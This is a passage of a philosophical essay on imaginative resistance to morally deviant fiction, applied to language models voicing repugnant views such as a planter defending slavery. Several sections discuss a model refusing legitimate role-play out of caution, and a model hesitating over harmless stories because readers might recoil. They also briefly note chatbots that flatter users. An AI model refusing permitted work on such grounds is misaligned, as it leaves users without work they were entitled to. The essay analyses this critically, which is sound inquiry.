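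Franzén looks to feelings. In his view people leave their beliefs behind when they enter a story and take their feelings in with them, and their feelings determine what words like "right" and "beautiful" apply to. He makes this precise by judging each sentence against a pair ⟨*w*, *s*⟩, where *w* is a world and *s* is a sensibility, meaning a complete set of verdicts on what is cruel, lovely, right and so on. The words "in the story" then work like this:

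> "In the story, φ" is true at ⟨*w*, *s*⟩ exactly when φ is true at ⟨*w′*, *s*⟩ for every world *w′* that fits the story.

The story changes the world in which φ is evaluated, but the sensibility *s* remains the reader's. If φ is "Craig had a gun in his glovebox", its truth depends only on the world, which the author has settled. If φ is "Craig did the right thing", its truth also depends on *s*. Every world that fits the story contains the shooting, but the shooting is wrong by the reader's sensibility, so φ is false in the story. Disapproval alone would not have this effect. Readers disapprove of a fictional massacre and still accept that it took place, because "massacre" does not get its meaning from their feelings in the way that Franzén thinks "right" does.

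People can briefly adopt someone else's sensibility. Someone watching a cat eat may say that the cat food is really tasty, and nobody supposes the speaker wants some. Franzén thinks readers do the same when they treat the Giselda sentence as the narrator's opinion. His account resembles Yablo's, and it explains why the verdict fails better than it explains why anyone refuses it. To explain the refusal, he turns to Hume, who wrote that a man confident of his moral standard is "justly jealous of it" and will not distort his feelings to please a writer.

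One of his examples shows that this jealousy can occur even when people understand the view they reject. Suppose a novel about Nelson Mandela presents the fight against apartheid as morally reprehensible. Many people believed that, and a historian of apartheid could explain their reasons in detail. The historian would still not accept the judgment, even as true in the novel.

Readers who supported apartheid would presumably have easily accepted a story that endorsed it, which suggests that resistance depends partly on a reader's community. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adam Green (2024) connects resistance with "moral dumbfounding", in which people have a strong moral reaction but cannot give a clear reason for it. When a moral community regards a position as unacceptable, Green argues, its members stop treating it as a possible subject of discussion, even in a story.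 They restate the limits or reject the story, and they do so more firmly the more widely their community condemns the position. If that is what happens, a class that assigns somebody a speech in defence of slavery has agreed to treat the question as open temporarily, while a reader who comes across the same speech elsewhere has made no such agreement.

### Supposing a premise and inhabiting an outlook

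In an ethics seminar, a student can suppose that a girl's life is worth less than a boy's and conclude that boys should get scarce medicine first and that a family able to feed only one child should feed the son. The student may find these conclusions ugly but can reach them easily. It is much harder to see things as the midwife in the last section does, which would mean feeling disappointed at the sight of a newborn girl, hearing the mother's crying as self-indulgence, and starting to count the dowry.

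Moran distinguished hypothetical from dramatic imagination. In hypothetical imagination, a person assumes that something is true and works out what would follow. In dramatic imagination, a person tries on an outlook together with its emotions, as in a rehearsal. Moran thought that people's emotional responses to fiction are real and that engaging with a story mostly requires something other than accepting propositions. His altered *Macbeth* is hard to imagine in both ways, since its verdict on the murder doesn't make sense and the outlook behind that verdict is hard to share.

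Uku Tooming adds that the engaged kind of imagining needs mental images and supposing does not. Someone who imagines the killing will picture a nurse handing over a baby in a blanket, and Giselda's face. These images don't fit the claim that she is doing the right thing. The student in the seminar is only supposing that the claim is true, so no images interfere.

Elisabeth Camp used Moran's idea to explain why readers resist only sometimes. If emotional responses to fiction are real, it is puzzling that people often respond to events in a novel quite differently than they would in life. Camp argues that readers are asked to take on a story's perspective, and that their responses change when they do. When the perspective is too alien, they resist for moral, prudential or aesthetic reasons, and not always voluntarily. Because a perspective is open-ended, nobody can take one on just by agreeing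 to a list of claims. The student who supposes that girls matter less can stop after two inferences, while the midwife who holds that perspective will also apply it to the next birth.

According to Franzén, Camp cites Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* as a case where readers do take on the narrator's perspective, temporarily excusing what Humbert Humbert does to a child. Franzén doubts that this happens, and thinks the novel is powerful partly because readers do not condone him. Both may be right about different readers, or about the same reader at different points in the novel.

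The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Emine Hande Tuna's proposal for reconciling the cantians and the wontians. Tuna distinguishes imagining a story panoramically, which means considering everything in it together and making it consistent, as people try to do with their beliefs, from imagining it selectively, which means attending to one part and ignoring the rest. Tuna holds that readers *cannot* imagine moral deviations panoramically and *will not* imagine them selectively.

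Xhignesse, whose work influenced Tuna, illustrates the difference with an example from *Othello*, although it involves no moral deviance. Othello says in Act III that a sorceress gave his mother the handkerchief, and in Act V that his father did. A playgoer can take in each speech as it comes, but someone who thinks about the play afterwards has to decide whether Othello was lying.

For Giselda, this means that a reader could let the midwife's contempt colour their reading of a paragraph or two, as long as they kept out everything else they know about girls. They would fail only if they tried to fit her verdict together with the rest of what they know. I find this the most useful of the theories for thinking about requests to voice a view, because people can refuse only what they are able to do. If selective imagining is possible, people can refuse to do it, and we can ask whether they are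 right to.

### The export argument

Gendler was explaining why readers balk. Her theory also suggests an argument that they have good reason to:

1. The work asks its audience to agree with something about the actual world.
2. Taking up the work's outlook, even in imagination, brings a risk of keeping it.
3. The audience has reason not to keep it.
4. So the audience has reason to decline to take it up.

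Some novels are meant to change their readers' moral beliefs about the actual world, and Stock gives *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and *Hard Times* as examples. But nobody who reads Walton's article thinks that he is recommending infanticide, and his sentence about Giselda still jars. Gendler could say that it feels like a recommendation. That would be enough to explain the reaction, but the argument for declining starts from the premise that someone is recommending something, and the reader knows that nobody is.

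Franzén also objects to Gendler's reasons for singling out morality. People disagree about whether a human being is essentially a soul, and the answer is presumably the same in every possible world. By Gendler's two conditions, then, Dante's *Inferno* should provoke resistance in anyone who thinks that people are living bodies. Franzén holds that view, yet he reads the poem with no inclination to argue. He grants that Gendler could reply that moral claims, unlike claims about souls, express a perspective. I think that reply is right, and it makes the outlook a claim expresses more important than the proposition itself.

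Whether people keep an outlook they have taken up is partly an empirical matter. Experiments show that readers pick up beliefs from fiction, but acquiring a false belief about a disease is very different from acquiring a new view of girls. Franzén gives a reason to take the risk seriously. Readers can accept dragons in a novel without believing in them, but when a novel changes how they feel about something, it also changes how they feel about the real thing. However, actors play murderers for whole seasons and historians study slaveholders' letters for decades, mostly without adopting their outlooks. A change of feeling may also last no longer than the book. And people may be most likely to keep the outlooks they never noticed taking up, in which case refusing the obvious ones gives limited protection.

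A slaveholder who opened *Uncle Tom's Cabin* in 1852 could have claimed that he had reason not to keep its outlook, just as a reader today can claim about his. He could see that the book was meant to change his mind about actual slavery, he might have feared that it would, and by his own lights he had every reason not to let it. The argument therefore protects whatever outlook the reader already has. Hume's condition that a man be "confident of the rectitude" of his standard does not help, since the slaveholder was confident too. The argument works only for someone who judges the outlook correctly, and it gives no way to tell who does. Some cases of resistance also involve no settled judgement. Anna Mahtani's *Imaginative resistance without conflict* (2012) considers a character called Lucy who does something morally ambiguous. Mahtani expects readers to resist if the author simply pronounces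 it right, although they have not judged it wrong themselves.

Even if all three premises hold, they establish only *a* reason to decline. The history student who wants the planter's speech also has a reason to read it, which may be stronger. The student could also lower the risk by reading the speech alongside a reply or by stopping halfway. Camp allows that the recoil can be involuntary, and in those cases the argument may justify the reader's reaction without being its cause.

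### A debate speech and an evening with the planter

Suppose two people ask a language model to speak as the planter. One was assigned the pro-slavery side in a classroom debate about the 1850s and wants a four-minute speech. The other wants to play a nephew who has come to learn the business, and to spend the evening talking with the planter. The export argument applies to a different part of each request.

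Taken literally, the debate speech claims that slavery in real states was just, so it calls for agreement about the actual world more directly than most novels do. The class doesn't take this as a real request for agreement, because everybody knows that the speaker drew that side by lot. Listeners also don't have to inhabit the planter's outlook much. They can follow the speech by hypothetical imagination alone, granting that scripture permits slavery and seeing what is supposed to follow. A skilled advocate will want to do more, and will describe the grateful old servant by the fire so that listeners see him as the planter does. A model can keep the speech close to supposing by leaving the servant out and concentrating on the premises, which the other side has to answer.

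The evening with the planter involves, on the face of it, no claims about the actual world, since both parties know that they are playing. But it requires them to take up much more of the outlook. To play the planter well, the model has to react to whatever the nephew says, which takes a perspective in Camp's sense. The user, as the nephew, has to go along with that perspective for hours and laugh in the right places. If taking up an outlook risks keeping it, the risk is greater here than in the classroom. If the user starts asking the planter about the news or a real neighbour, the planter is then offering a way of looking at the actual world, and the game no longer cancels the request for agreement.

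All this concerns what the user might keep from the outlook. Whether a model carries anything over from a role is a separate, empirical question. The argument gives the user a reason to decline, but someone who knowingly asks for an evening with a slaveholder may already have considered that reason and decided to go ahead. A model that refuses on these grounds overrules that decision, and would need a further reason to do so, such as signs that the user is a child or has begun to express the nephew's opinions when speaking as himself.

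## Whether human resistance tracks real wrongness

People's reluctance to go along with a story can guide a model only if that reluctance responds to what is wrong with a request. It should be stronger when a claim excuses serious harm than when a claim is merely odd, and it should stay the same when nothing morally relevant has changed. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have tested some of this by giving people very short stories and asking how easily they can imagine the claims in them, or how far those claims are true in the story. Such experiments cannot establish that an act is wrong, but if people's ratings change while the act stays the same, something other than its wrongness must be causing the change.

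### Accepting the character and rejecting the verdict

The most consistent finding is that people readily accept a character who approves of something terrible but resist a story in which that character is right. Campbell and colleagues, in *Emotion in imaginative resistance* (2021), studied the reactions of 176 people to stories about harmful acts. Participants would not accept that the acts were morally acceptable in the world of the story, whatever the author claimed, but they had no trouble imagining that the person doing the harm thought they were. A second study with 167 people gave the same result. Walton anticipated this when he allowed that a whole planet might approve of genocide and still be wrong about it.

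Writers seem to have the same difficulty as readers. Black and Barnes (2020), in *Morality and the imagination*, asked whether people also resist when they have to do something rather than just imagine it. *Empirically investigating imaginative resistance*, by Black, describes a study of this kind that asked participants to invent a world where Giselda did the right thing because her baby was a girl. They wrote more words for this than for two non-moral scenarios, but were more likely to say afterwards that they had failed, and that Giselda had not done the right thing in the world they had described. Distrust of the author can hardly explain their resistance, since they wrote the descriptions themselves. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to what a user asks a model to do.

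Some people avoid immoral characters even when nobody claims the characters are right. Black stopped watching *Breaking Bad* after six episodes, although she knew its makers did not approve of Walter White. She suggests widening the definition of imaginative resistance to cover such cases. The wider definition would capture more of what makes people uncomfortable, but it would make resistance a worse guide to real wrongness, because discomfort at a truthful and disapproving portrait of a drug dealer would count as resistance too.

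### The same sacrifice in Texas and in Mexico

Liao, Strohminger and Sripada (2014), in *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance*, found the same split between character and verdict in an experiment on genre. Thirty American adults each read two stories with nearly the same plot. In one, presented as part of a police procedural and set in Texas in 2010, a preacher announces during a period of darkness that the almighty wants the youngest girl sacrificed to bring back the light, and Mary reluctantly hands over her newborn daughter. In the other, presented as part of a creation myth, an Aztec high priest announces that the gods want the youngest girl sacrificed to renew the sun, and Ixchel hands over hers. Participants then rated two statements about each mother from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

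| Average rating | Mary, police procedural | Ixchel, Aztec myth |
|---|---|---|
| She believed she did the right thing | 5.60 | 5.93 |
| She did the right thing, in the world of the story | 3.03 | 4.17 |

The small difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the difference in the second row was large and statistically significant (p = 0.002). Liao later wrote in *Imaginative Resistance, Narrative Engagement, Genre* that participants thought Ixchel's action was right in her world, but an average of 4.17 on a scale with a midpoint of 4 supports a weaker conclusion. Answers varied widely for both stories, and the scale had no option for having no opinion, so participants were probably divided about Ixchel and mostly against Mary.

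This result was replicated when 20 research teams in eight countries tried to repeat a sample of 40 experimental philosophy studies. Cova, Strickland and colleagues report in *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* that roughly 70% of the studies replicated. Because the replications followed the original designs as closely as possible, this one confirms that people rate the two stories differently but doesn't explain why.

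The stories may differ in their facts. In a creation myth the gods exist and the sun may really go out, so Ixchel gives up one child to save everybody. In a police procedural the preacher is presumably deluded or lying, and Mary's baby dies for nothing. If readers assume this, genre changes the facts, as the salt works did in Giselda's story, but not readers' moral principles. Liao thinks instead that readers of a myth may accept a different principle while they read, that whatever the gods command is right. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct. If the first is, people were reluctant because of something morally relevant after all.

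That defence works less well for Liao and colleagues' experiment with an imitation Greek myth. Hippolytos, who is in love with Larisa, tricks her into eating a mint leaf that binds her to him for eternity. Her mother appeals to Zeus, who declares the trick just, and Larisa becomes Hippolytos's wife. Nothing in the story suggests that the trick benefited anyone else. Among the 107 University of Michigan undergraduates who took part, those who disagreed more strongly with Zeus found it harder to accept that the trick was right in the story (a correlation of 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match) and harder to imagine that it was (0.39).

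This is what one would hope for, but 33 of the students also rated their familiarity with Greek mythology, and the more familiar they were, the more easily they accepted the trick (0.52) and imagined it to be right (0.54). Knowing many myths does not make it less wrong to trap a woman into marriage. The sample is small, and people who like myths may differ from others in ways the questionnaire did not cover. Still, Stuart reports in *Experimental philosophy of imagination and creativity* that Black, Capps and Barnes (2018) also found less resistance among people who knew more literature, especially science fiction, fantasy and contemporary fiction. People who preferred romance and mystery tended to resist more. The pattern held for both moral and non-moral claims, so it probably reflects reading habits more than conscience.

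Liao's theory would explain these habits. Each genre has conventions about what can be true in its worlds, and experienced readers learn to expect them. In science fiction a spaceship can outrun light, and in a cartoon Wile E. Coyote's pain hardly matters morally. On this theory, a morally deviant claim provokes resistance when it also breaks the conventions of its genre. Readers apply their expectations quickly and without noticing. Liao and colleagues suspect that this is why philosophers who examined their own reactions attributed their resistance to the deviant sentence and overlooked the genre. Other people who report resistance may be just as mistaken about its cause.

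Liao also holds that resistance typically arises when people engage with a narrative for pleasure, unlike a student who reads a novel only to pass a test or a censor who watches a film to count the violent scenes. The history student who wants the planter's speech may therefore feel no resistance to it, even though the speech is just as repugnant.

Liao also compares the rules of a genre to the rules of a game, which bind whoever is playing but do not settle whether anyone should play. Liao adds that authors cannot choose a genre just by declaring it. Douglas Adams could not have made *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* a work of realism, however sincerely he meant to. Similarly, a user who types "black comedy" above a request for a pamphlet praising a massacre does not make the pamphlet a comedy. Even an accurate label only determines which conventions the model should follow if it decides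 to write the piece.

### Strange claims and wrong ones

Philosophers have often assumed that moral claims are unusually hard to imagine. In *Impossible or improbable*, Barnes and Black (2016) compared morally deviant scenarios with merely unlikely ones and self-contradictory ones. Participants found the deviant scenarios harder to imagine than the unlikely ones but easier than the contradictory ones. Asked to choose, a clear majority called the morally deviant worlds improbable rather than impossible. The exceptions were participants who had given these worlds the maximum difficulty rating. Theories that attribute the difficulty to impossibility therefore describe a minority's experience better than most people's.

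This research also weakens Gendler's theory. According to Black, people find the impossible sum in "The Tower of Goldbach" at least as hard to imagine as Giselda having done the right thing, whereas Gendler's argument relied on readers finding the sum much easier. Two large studies in which Black asked separately about ability and willingness to imagine give Gendler some support. People were less willing than able to imagine morally deviant scenarios, and showed little or no such gap for most non-moral ones. But the gap was nearly as large for dystopias, such as an England where wolves roam the towns, even though imagining a dystopia doesn't require approving of it.

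Kim, Kneer and Stuart, in *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance*, suspected that philosophers had been comparing very strange moral claims with fairly ordinary fantasies. Their experiment had 845 participants in the United States and six scenarios. Three scenarios contained evaluative claims, one each about morality, humour and beauty, and three contained descriptive claims, such as that Giselda had a multiple birth. Each claim came in four strengths, so Giselda had anything from twins to octuplets. In the beauty scenario, a student of Picasso covers a whole canvas in the yellow of the McDonald's arches, and the result is described as anything from "somewhat beautiful" to one of the most beautiful works ever made.

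Each participant saw one version of one scenario. They rated how unusual and surprising the claim was and how much a world where it was true would differ from ours. Kim and colleagues averaged these ratings into a "weirdness" score. Participants also rated how difficult the claim was to imagine, to what extent it was possible to imagine, and to what extent it would be true in a work of fiction.

Weirdness accounted for 27% of the variation in how hard claims were to imagine, and whether the claim was evaluative or descriptive accounted for only another 2%. The results for possibility were similar. For whether people accepted claims as true in the story, weirdness accounted for 6% and the kind of claim for another 13%. Stuart's later survey gives the impression that the difference between evaluative and descriptive claims disappeared once the researchers allowed for weirdness, which is roughly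 right for how hard claims are to imagine but wrong for whether people accept them as true in a story.

In *A Dual Process Model of Imaginative Resistance*, Kim reports Stuart's suggestion for why truth is different. Calling something true can have social and moral consequences even when the subject is a fiction, and people may feel responsible for those consequences. This fits the moral case better than the yellow canvas, since little depends on whether anyone calls the canvas beautiful. Kim agrees that the explanation may not extend to aesthetic claims.

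If difficulty mostly reflects weirdness, it is a poor guide to wrongness. What people find unusual depends on what they have met before, which is why Hume mentioned "long custom". A reader who grew up on a plantation in the 1850s would have found nothing unusual in the planter's speech. The strength of the reaction is also misleading. Killing a baby is far worse than overpraising a painting, but in the pilot for this experiment, people sometimes resisted non-moral evaluations more than moral ones.

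However, the experiment may understate the role of morality. Only one of its six scenarios made a moral claim. The weirdness score is also partly a moral measure, because anyone convinced that infanticide is wrong would be very surprised to learn that Giselda did the right thing. When the researchers controlled for weirdness, they probably removed some of the moral reaction too.

### Who resists most

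People differ greatly in how much they resist. When Black explains the idea with the Giselda sentence, some people say they can imagine anything, while others do not even want to think about it. *Measuring the unimaginable* (Black and Barnes, 2017) introduced a questionnaire for this trait, the Imaginative Resistance Scale. The scale is internally consistent, with a reliability of 0.92 out of a possible 1. Scores also helped to predict how hard people would find deviant scenarios, even after the researchers controlled for gender, political orientation and three related traits. The scale evidently measures something stable about a person, but a person could consistently resist things that are not really wrong.

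People who resist more tend to be more easily disgusted. In Black's samples, they are also more concerned with moral purity, the idea that some acts degrade or contaminate a person. Sabo and Giner-Sorolla found in *Imagining wrong* that fiction does less to excuse violations of purity than it does to excuse harm. Many people have condemned interracial marriage and homosexuality as impure without being able to point to a victim. If resistance depends heavily on concerns about purity, it will be strong in some cases where nobody does anything wrong.

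Black also tried to change people's resistance by making them think about disease or cleanliness. Answering questions about infectious disease and rating cleaning products both lowered resistance in women. In men, the disease questions raised it and the product ratings had no effect. Black has not tried to explain this pattern, and it deserves little weight until someone repeats the experiments.

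Campbell and colleagues found a more encouraging connection. In their second study, and in a third with 210 participants, resistance was greatest among people who felt worse when they imagined the harm and who were also low in either psychopathy or anxiety. If resistance is a response to harm, callous people should resist less. The result for anxiety is harder to interpret. Anxious people feel bad about many things, so their distress at a story may have less to do with the particular act, and their anxiety doesn't affect whether the act was wrong.

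### Wrongs that readers overlook

Participants in these experiments are asked the moral question directly. Readers of a novel seldom are, and they can miss a wrong that they would have condemned if asked. Bradford Skow gives the example of a negligent father whom readers accept because nobody raises how he treats his children. Such a story might concern an inventor who spends the summer in his workshop while his children, aged six and eight, cross a lake in a leaking boat and meet smugglers. Readers enjoy the adventure, but many would object if the last line called the inventor an excellent father, even though that line would add no further neglect. People's failure to resist a story may therefore show only that they have not considered the moral question.

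Even when audiences notice a wrong, they may judge it differently depending on who commits it. Adriana Clavel-Vázquez (2018) argues that they forgive ruthless heroes but not ruthless heroines. As Stuart explains the argument, Han Solo, the smuggler in *Star Wars*, behaves as the surrounding culture expects men to behave, while a woman who did the same things would break its expectations of women. Audiences would then resist her even if they personally reject those expectations. Stuart lists this among the claims that experimenters could still test. A simple test would give half the participants a story about a smuggler called Jack and the other half the same story about a smuggler called Jill. Since the characters do the same things, any difference in resistance would come from their gender.

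Kris Goffin and Stacie Friend (2022) think resistance protects readers against bias but is itself biased. A reader who notices that every servant in a novel is stupid and dishonest can refuse to see servants that way, but one who already sees them that way is likely to read on without noticing the pattern. Resistance therefore protects readers least against prejudices they already have, and a whole readership can share a prejudice.

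### One phenomenon or several

Cain Todd denies that there is a single phenomenon to explain. He thinks fictional worlds do not consist of "isolated, a-contextual single propositions", and that philosophers had to invent sentences like the one about Giselda because real fiction contains so few. On his account, the supposed puzzle arises because philosophers present a claim without the context readers would use to interpret it.

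Black's experience supports Todd's view of real fiction. After hours of searching for short passages to use in experiments, she found only one that was explicit enough, in Haruki Murakami's *1Q84*. Even Cormac McCarthy's violent *Blood Meridian* contains no explicit claim that the violence is right. Liao replies that Walton, Gendler and the others presented their sentences as parts of stories, however short, and never claimed that the sentences were puzzling in isolation. Liao and colleagues also take their experiments to show that ordinary people resist, and Campbell's results are consistent with this. But neither narrator in the Texas and Mexico stories says that the mother did the right thing. Participants first read that claim in the questionnaire, as the kind of isolated sentence that Todd distrusts.

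Todd's claim that these reactions are not all of one kind looks much stronger than the claim that nobody outside philosophy has them. If he meant the latter, the experiments refute him. Difficulty in imagining a claim and refusal to accept it as true depend on different features, and unwillingness extends to dystopias that contain no deviant claim. Anyone who proposes to use "imaginative resistance" to decide what a model should write therefore has to specify which of these reactions they mean.

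Dain's objection would apply even if people's reactions were measured perfectly. Dain argues that fiction changes people's minds by letting them enter other moral outlooks. Black mentions Ursula Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness*, which might make readers more accepting of gender fluidity, and which some people would ban for that reason. A reader who recoils from the novel may be avoiding a change for the better, as the slaveholder who recoiled from *Uncle Tom's Cabin* would have been. A model that refused whenever people were likely to recoil would fail both the readers and the writers of such novels.

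### What can be learned from a recoil

Readers' refusal to accept a story's moral verdict is the most informative kind of resistance. People object when a story presents harm as right, but hardly at all when only a character thinks so. If readers balk at a passage a model drafted, they probably took it to mean that the harm was right, rather than that a character thought it was. This is useful to know because the user may have wanted the character's opinion.

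A developer can learn more by changing one detail of a story and seeing whether people still object. If people condemn a smuggler named Jill but forgive one named Jack, they were responding to the smuggler's sex. The developer could also move the story from Texas to ancient Mexico to see whether an objection disappears, but would then have to check whether readers had also assumed different facts.

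A model that relies on predictions of readers' discomfort can hesitate over harmless stories and overlook wrongs in others. Suppose one user asks for a story about an island people who honour their dead by eating them, and another asks for a cheerful retelling of the myth of Hippolytos and Larisa that ends with the wedding. The funeral would disgust many readers, so the model would hesitate to write it even though it harms nobody. But it would readily write the wedding, which presents a woman's permanent captivity as a happy ending and yet might trouble hardly anyone who grew up on Greek myths. The model would do better to consider who gets hurt in each story and whether the text treats the injury as right.

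## Speaking for a view without asserting it

A reader who recoils from the midwife's speech can close the book. A user who asks a model for such a speech is asking it to be the writer, and a writer who declines leaves someone else without the text they wanted. People also hold writers responsible for their words in a way they do not hold readers, who are not asked to answer for the planter's opinion of the people he owns.

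Parts of the debate apply to writers. If Weatherson is right about what stories can make true, every author faces that limit. Gendler's concern about keeping an outlook also has a much older counterpart about performers. But neither point settles whether someone who voices a view also vouches for it. Novelists, actors and barristers voice views they do not hold, and hardly anyone calls them liars for it.

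### Plato's worry about performers

In Book III of the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates distinguish two ways of telling a story. A poet narrates when he speaks as himself and imitates when he speaks as if he were somebody else. Socrates' example is the opening of the *Iliad*, where Homer first reports that the priest Chryses came to ransom his daughter, and then delivers the plea as though he were Chryses. Socrates retells the scene in prose, turning the speeches into reports, to show that a poet could do without imitation. A historian who summarises the planter's arguments is narrating, while a model that speaks as the planter is imitating.

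Socrates wants the future guardians of his city to imitate only people worth resembling, such as the brave and the self-controlled. They should not imitate cowards, drunkards or madmen, because imitation that begins in childhood becomes second nature in body, voice and thought. Guardians still need to know about mad and wicked people, so under Plato's rule they may summarize what such people say, as a historian would, but not speak as them. A decent man may still imitate a bad one in fun, or on the rare occasions when the bad one behaves well. If a poet who can imitate anything arrives, the city will anoint him with myrrh, crown him with wool and send him to another city.

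A language model that can play hundreds of roles resembles that poet, but Plato's reason may not apply to it. He was thinking of children who recited Homer aloud for years while their characters formed. If his worry has a counterpart in language models, it more likely concerns training, when a developer forms the default character, than one evening with the planter. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, reports that training Claude to show even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is.

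Even if Plato was right about how imitation affects the imitator, he did not show that the imitator tells anyone something false. A guardian who plays a coward may become more cowardly without having recommended cowardice.

### Searle's pretended assertions

John Searle's *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975) deals with that other question. Searle began with the rules of ordinary assertion. A person who asserts something commits to its truth, should be able to give evidence or reasons for it, and should believe it. He compared a newspaper report with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a young officer potters about a garden near Dublin in April 1916. A reporter who invented the officer would have broken all of these rules, but readers don't expect Murdoch, who did invent him, to have evidence that he existed.

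Searle argued that Murdoch pretends to make assertions, without intending to deceive anyone. Writer and reader share conventions that suspend the usual commitments of assertion. He rejected the idea that words mean something different in novels, because readers would then have to relearn the language before they could read one. When a story's narrator is also a character, the author pretends to be that character making assertions, as Arthur Conan Doyle pretended to be Dr Watson. The planter's speech works the same way.

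A novel can also contain genuine assertions. Searle thought that Tolstoy meant the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, about happy families being alike, as a claim about actual families. He added that authors can use pretended assertions to convey a serious message. A writer therefore cannot disown everything in a book by calling it a novel. The midwife's remark that a girl eats your bread and then carries off a dowry is pretence as long as she is the one saying it. If a model opened the story with the same remark, in the present tense and with no speaker, readers could reasonably take it as a claim about real girls.

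Searle held that a sentence is fiction because of its author's intention, not its wording. This is hard to apply to language models, since philosophers disagree about whether the models have intentions. It may be better to rely on the other half of his account, the shared conventions. People can check whether a user and a company both understood a text as a story, even if nobody can establish what the model intended.

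### Author, narrator, actor, advocate

Pretence does not describe a barrister very well, because she talks about the actual world and wants the jury to believe her. It therefore helps to distinguish four kinds of speaker who might voice the planter's view and ask what each is responsible for.

- The author of a plantation novel chooses what the planter says and what becomes of him. Readers can hold the author responsible for writing the book, for whatever it recommends as a whole, and for what it claims about real people. They cannot assume that the author shares the planter's opinions.
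- The narrator exists only inside the story. Other characters may call him a liar, but nobody can sue him or demand an apology. He therefore cannot relieve the author of any responsibility.
- An actor speaks lines that somebody else wrote, and answers for taking the part and for how she plays it. If she improvises, she chooses the words too, and answers for them as an author would.
- An advocate argues about real events before people who have to decide something. She need not believe her conclusion, but she may not lie about the facts. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers state that representing a client does not amount to endorsing the client's views, and a separate rule forbids knowingly false statements of fact to a court.

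An advocate in court is free to argue for a view she may not hold because an opponent will answer her, a judge can stop her, and the jurors know that she speaks for one side. A classroom debate has most of these safeguards. A user alone with a chatbot hears no opposing case unless they ask for one.

A chatbot can be any of these speakers, depending on the request. When it drafts the pro-slavery speech for a student, it is a ghostwriter for an advocate, because the student will deliver the speech. When it plays the planter, it is an improvising actor. When it writes a novel, it is an author who invents narrators. If the user interrupts the role-play to ask whether the planter's figures about factory workers are right, the default character has to answer as itself. A chat window has no costumes or curtain to mark this change, and it shows the planter and the default character in the same typeface,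 sometimes within a single message.

The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished the "animator", who produces an utterance, from the "author", who selects the words, and the "principal", whose position the words express. A press secretary reading a prepared statement is only the animator. A chatbot playing the planter is both animator and author, but it is much less obvious who the principal is. It could be the user who asked, a business that built a product on the model, the company that trained the model, or nobody.

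### If everything a chatbot says is make-believe

The philosopher Fintan Mallory argued in 2023 that chatbot speech is always make-believe, even when no one has asked for a story. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem he was trying to solve. Most theories of meaning seem to imply that a chatbot's output is strictly meaningless. Depending on the theory, a speaker must have the right mental states, have the right causal connections to the things spoken about, or follow a community's conventions. A chatbot arguably meets none of these requirements, yet people plainly get something out of what it writes.

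Mallory builds on Walton's theory of make-believe, in which a prop is an object that directs what people imagine, such as a cup that children playing doctor use as a stethoscope. On Mallory's view, a chatbot's text is a prop that lets users imagine that a person produced it. The text is "fictionally meaningful" even if it is literally meaningless. Mallory can say this without treating users as deluded about what the chatbot is or crediting it with abilities it lacks.

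He describes the game as "prop-oriented", a term that also comes from Walton. In some games people care about the imagined world, but in a prop-oriented game they use the imagining to learn about the prop or about something real. Walton's example was telling someone that the Italian town of Crotone is on the arch of the boot. The listener learns where Crotone is without caring about the imaginary boot. A user can likewise learn a real fact by pretending that a knowledgeable person is answering.

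Interviews give the theory some support. Voinea and colleagues quote a user of a "griefbot", a chatbot that imitates someone who has died. The user did not believe the chatbot was really the man it imitated and "just wanted to pretend". A woman with a chatbot partner compared the relationship to reading romance novels.

Mallory's theory does not show that the planter's words commit nobody, because it applies to everything a chatbot says. If all chatbot speech is make-believe, so is an answer about a drug dose, yet people rightly complain when that answer is wrong. So the make-believe that lets a user treat text as speech must still allow us to hold somebody to what the text says. To show that the planter's words commit nobody, we need a second layer of make-believe that separates the planter from the chatbot's default character. Marks and colleagues' account has the same structure, with the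 planter as a part that the Assistant plays.

### Fiction that answers back

Voinea and colleagues accept that users engage with chatbots as fictional characters, and they ask who is responsible when this leads to harm. They compare three media in four respects.

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's control | Complete until publication, slight afterwards | Developers set the rules and can issue patches, while players find ways around them | The company sets an initial personality and limits and can update both, while users determine much of the rest |
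| Fictional world | Fixed, and the same for every reader | Partly fixed and partly responsive | Changes with each message and adapts to one user |
| Type of engagement | Readers interpret a finished story | Players act within the rules | Users help to make the story |
| Structure | Separate sittings and a last page | Some games have levels, others run without a break | Available at any hour, with no natural end |

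The second and third rows matter most for the question of who is speaking. A novel's text is a prop that stays the same whatever the reader does, whereas a chatbot's text responds to the user, who both tells the chatbot what to imagine and follows what it writes. Voinea and colleagues describe a 28-year-old woman, Ayrin, who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. She decided that he would be possessive and protective, and told him about her life and her fantasies. Leo later told her that he had two other lovers, a detail that built on one of her fantasies but that she had not written, so she and ChatGPT both created Leo's world.

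Users also find it harder to see where such a fiction ends. Books have chapter headings and games have loading screens, but a chatbot's replies arrive in a window that looks like the one people use to message their friends. The chatbot may remember last week's conversation, flatter the user, and comment on the news or on the user's actual job. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction, and suspect that companies design it that way for commercial reasons. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, warns users that "everything Characters say is made up", but the rest of its design gives the opposite impression.

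The evening with the planter could easily spill out of the fiction. Suppose the user, as the nephew, says he feels sorry for a boy in the fields. The planter has an answer ready, and the user is disturbed that he can't think of a reply. He then types that his own grandfather used to talk this way about the men who worked for him. Either the nephew or the user could be speaking here. If the planter replies warmly about the grandfather, he is now commenting on a real man.

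Voinea and colleagues make reading sound more passive than it is. Readers of "Death on a Freeway" invent narrators and refuse to accept verdicts, and Stear's readers fill in a death that the text never mentions. But a reader who objects to the midwife in a printed story gets no answer, whereas in a chat the midwife replies to that particular objection. She then behaves much like an advocate under questioning, even when both parties call it a story.

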